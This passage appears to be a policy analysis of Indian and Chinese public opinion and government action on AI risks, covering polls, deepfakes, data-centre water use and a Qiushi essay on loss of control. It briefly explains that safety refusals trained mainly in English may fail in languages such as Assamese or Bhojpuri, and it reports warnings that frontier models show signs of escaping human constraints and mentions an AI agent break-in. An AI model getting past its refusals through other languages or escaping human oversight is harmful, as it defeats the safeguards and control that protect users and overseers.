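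Polls provide almost no evidence about this danger. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted India to regulate AI, but it did not ask them about police cameras, and a national average can hide a minority that feels otherwise. Pew interviewed extra people in mostly Muslim subdistricts, so it could check for this by publishing their responses on trust separately, if there are enough responses.

### Languages and water

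Researchers in the Global South have other objections to the usual agenda. Tattle complains that safety work deals mainly with English. This applies to frontier models because developers train them to refuse dangerous requests largely with examples in the languages they have most data for. If the refusal does not carry over into Assamese or Bhojpuri, a request that fails in English may succeed in those languages. Someone who asks for medical advice in an Indian language might also get a worse answer than someone who asks the same model in English.

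Ravindran agrees that the Global South lacks the data and benchmarks for testing frontier models, and said it also lacks an understanding of what safety means there. He said that MLCommons, an industry consortium, is now working on tests for underrepresented languages. Requiring developers to test a model in the main languages of any country where they sell it would be a modest rule, and India's market is large enough for its government to insist on one. The rule would also address something Indians already complain about, since unreliable answers were among the most common concerns in South Asia.

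Environmental harm is harder to address through oversight of frontier models. Testing models would not help a village that loses water to a data centre. The village needs a planning authority willing to refuse a permit, or a limit on how much water the site may draw. The Indian government is also buying computing power, so it has some reason to leave data centres' water use out of a paper on safety. Vaishnaw said in October that the government estimated its own need at 10,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, and would start with a tender for 5,000.

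### Who speaks for the public

Vaishnaw shares the concern about deepfakes that Indian victims and pollsters describe, but for somewhat different reasons. He talked mostly about people believing false narratives, while the Indians in McAfee's 2024 survey worried less about elections than about abuse and scams. A minister concerned mainly with false narratives will favour labels and takedown orders, but the survivors Equality Now interviewed wanted police to open cases.

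No Indian poll supports or contradicts the analysts on slowing down. The nearest evidence is Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which Indian respondents only slightly preferred safety to innovation. That result is imprecise but fits "Innovation over Restraint" fairly well. There is also some support for Ravindran's judgement that extinction is the wrong issue to open with in the Global South, since South Asian Claude users raised existential risk less often than most. However, loss of control was a common fear in Public First's 15-country poll, which included India. Any claim about what Indians think of frontier risk also covers many people who had not heard of AI a year earlier.

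The public has few chances to correct policymaking bodies. In April the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate AI policy. Vaishnaw chairs the group, which is made up of ministers and senior officials. Its job is to sort uses of AI into those India should deploy, pilot or defer, and to assess effects on jobs. A second committee, made up of experts, advises it. Nadkarni names industry associations and academics, including Ravindran, as members, but no group that represents fraud victims, women's organisations or minorities. The main group also leaves out the sectoral regulators, including the central bank, which had dealt with frontier risks more concretely than anyone else in the government.

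The critics are not elected either. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate and Tattle are worth listening to because they draw attention to people whom surveys reach badly, but they too are inferring what those people would say. If the consultation paper comes out, most replies will come from people who already follow policy consultations.

### Warnings from above in China

China's officials have made stronger statements about extreme risk than India's. In November 2026 "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential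 risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence". On 3 November the state's economic planning agency had said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported.

The polls don't suggest that the public demanded this, and most of the elite students whom Corvino and Li surveyed were not worried that AI could threaten humanity. Senior scientists such as Andrew Yao are the likelier source, since they had been giving similar warnings for some time and run institutions that advise the state. The party also has its own reasons, because it has always insisted on controlling information technology, and a system that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. Diplomats may find the language useful too, while governments argue over who should write the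 international rules.

The essay is not binding, and its effect on Chinese developers is not yet known. Since 2023 companies have had to complete a security assessment for some generative AI services before offering them to the public, but the assessments mostly check for banned content, and companies can avoid them for models they use only internally. Standards for the whole life of a system could close that gap if they cover training, though they could also turn out to be mostly paperwork.

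Still, the Chinese case suggests that a government can take loss of control seriously before its public fears it. India's central bank suggests the same on a much smaller scale. At this stage officials need little more than the public's permission, and both publics seem to give it. But a policy without popular pressure behind it depends on the people at the top. If the Chinese government decided that falling behind American laboratories was the greater danger, few people in China could hold it to what *Qiushi* printed. An Indian minister who dropped frontier models from the consultation paper would probably hear more complaints about deepfakes than about the omission.

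Official warnings may eventually change what people fear. *Qiushi* is written for party officials, and few ordinary chatbot users will have read the essay, but schools and state media often take up such themes later. If Ipsos's next surveys find that a larger share of Chinese respondents say AI makes them nervous, pollsters will have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of events, such as layoffs or another break-in by an AI agent. They could do this by asking people which dangers they have in mind.
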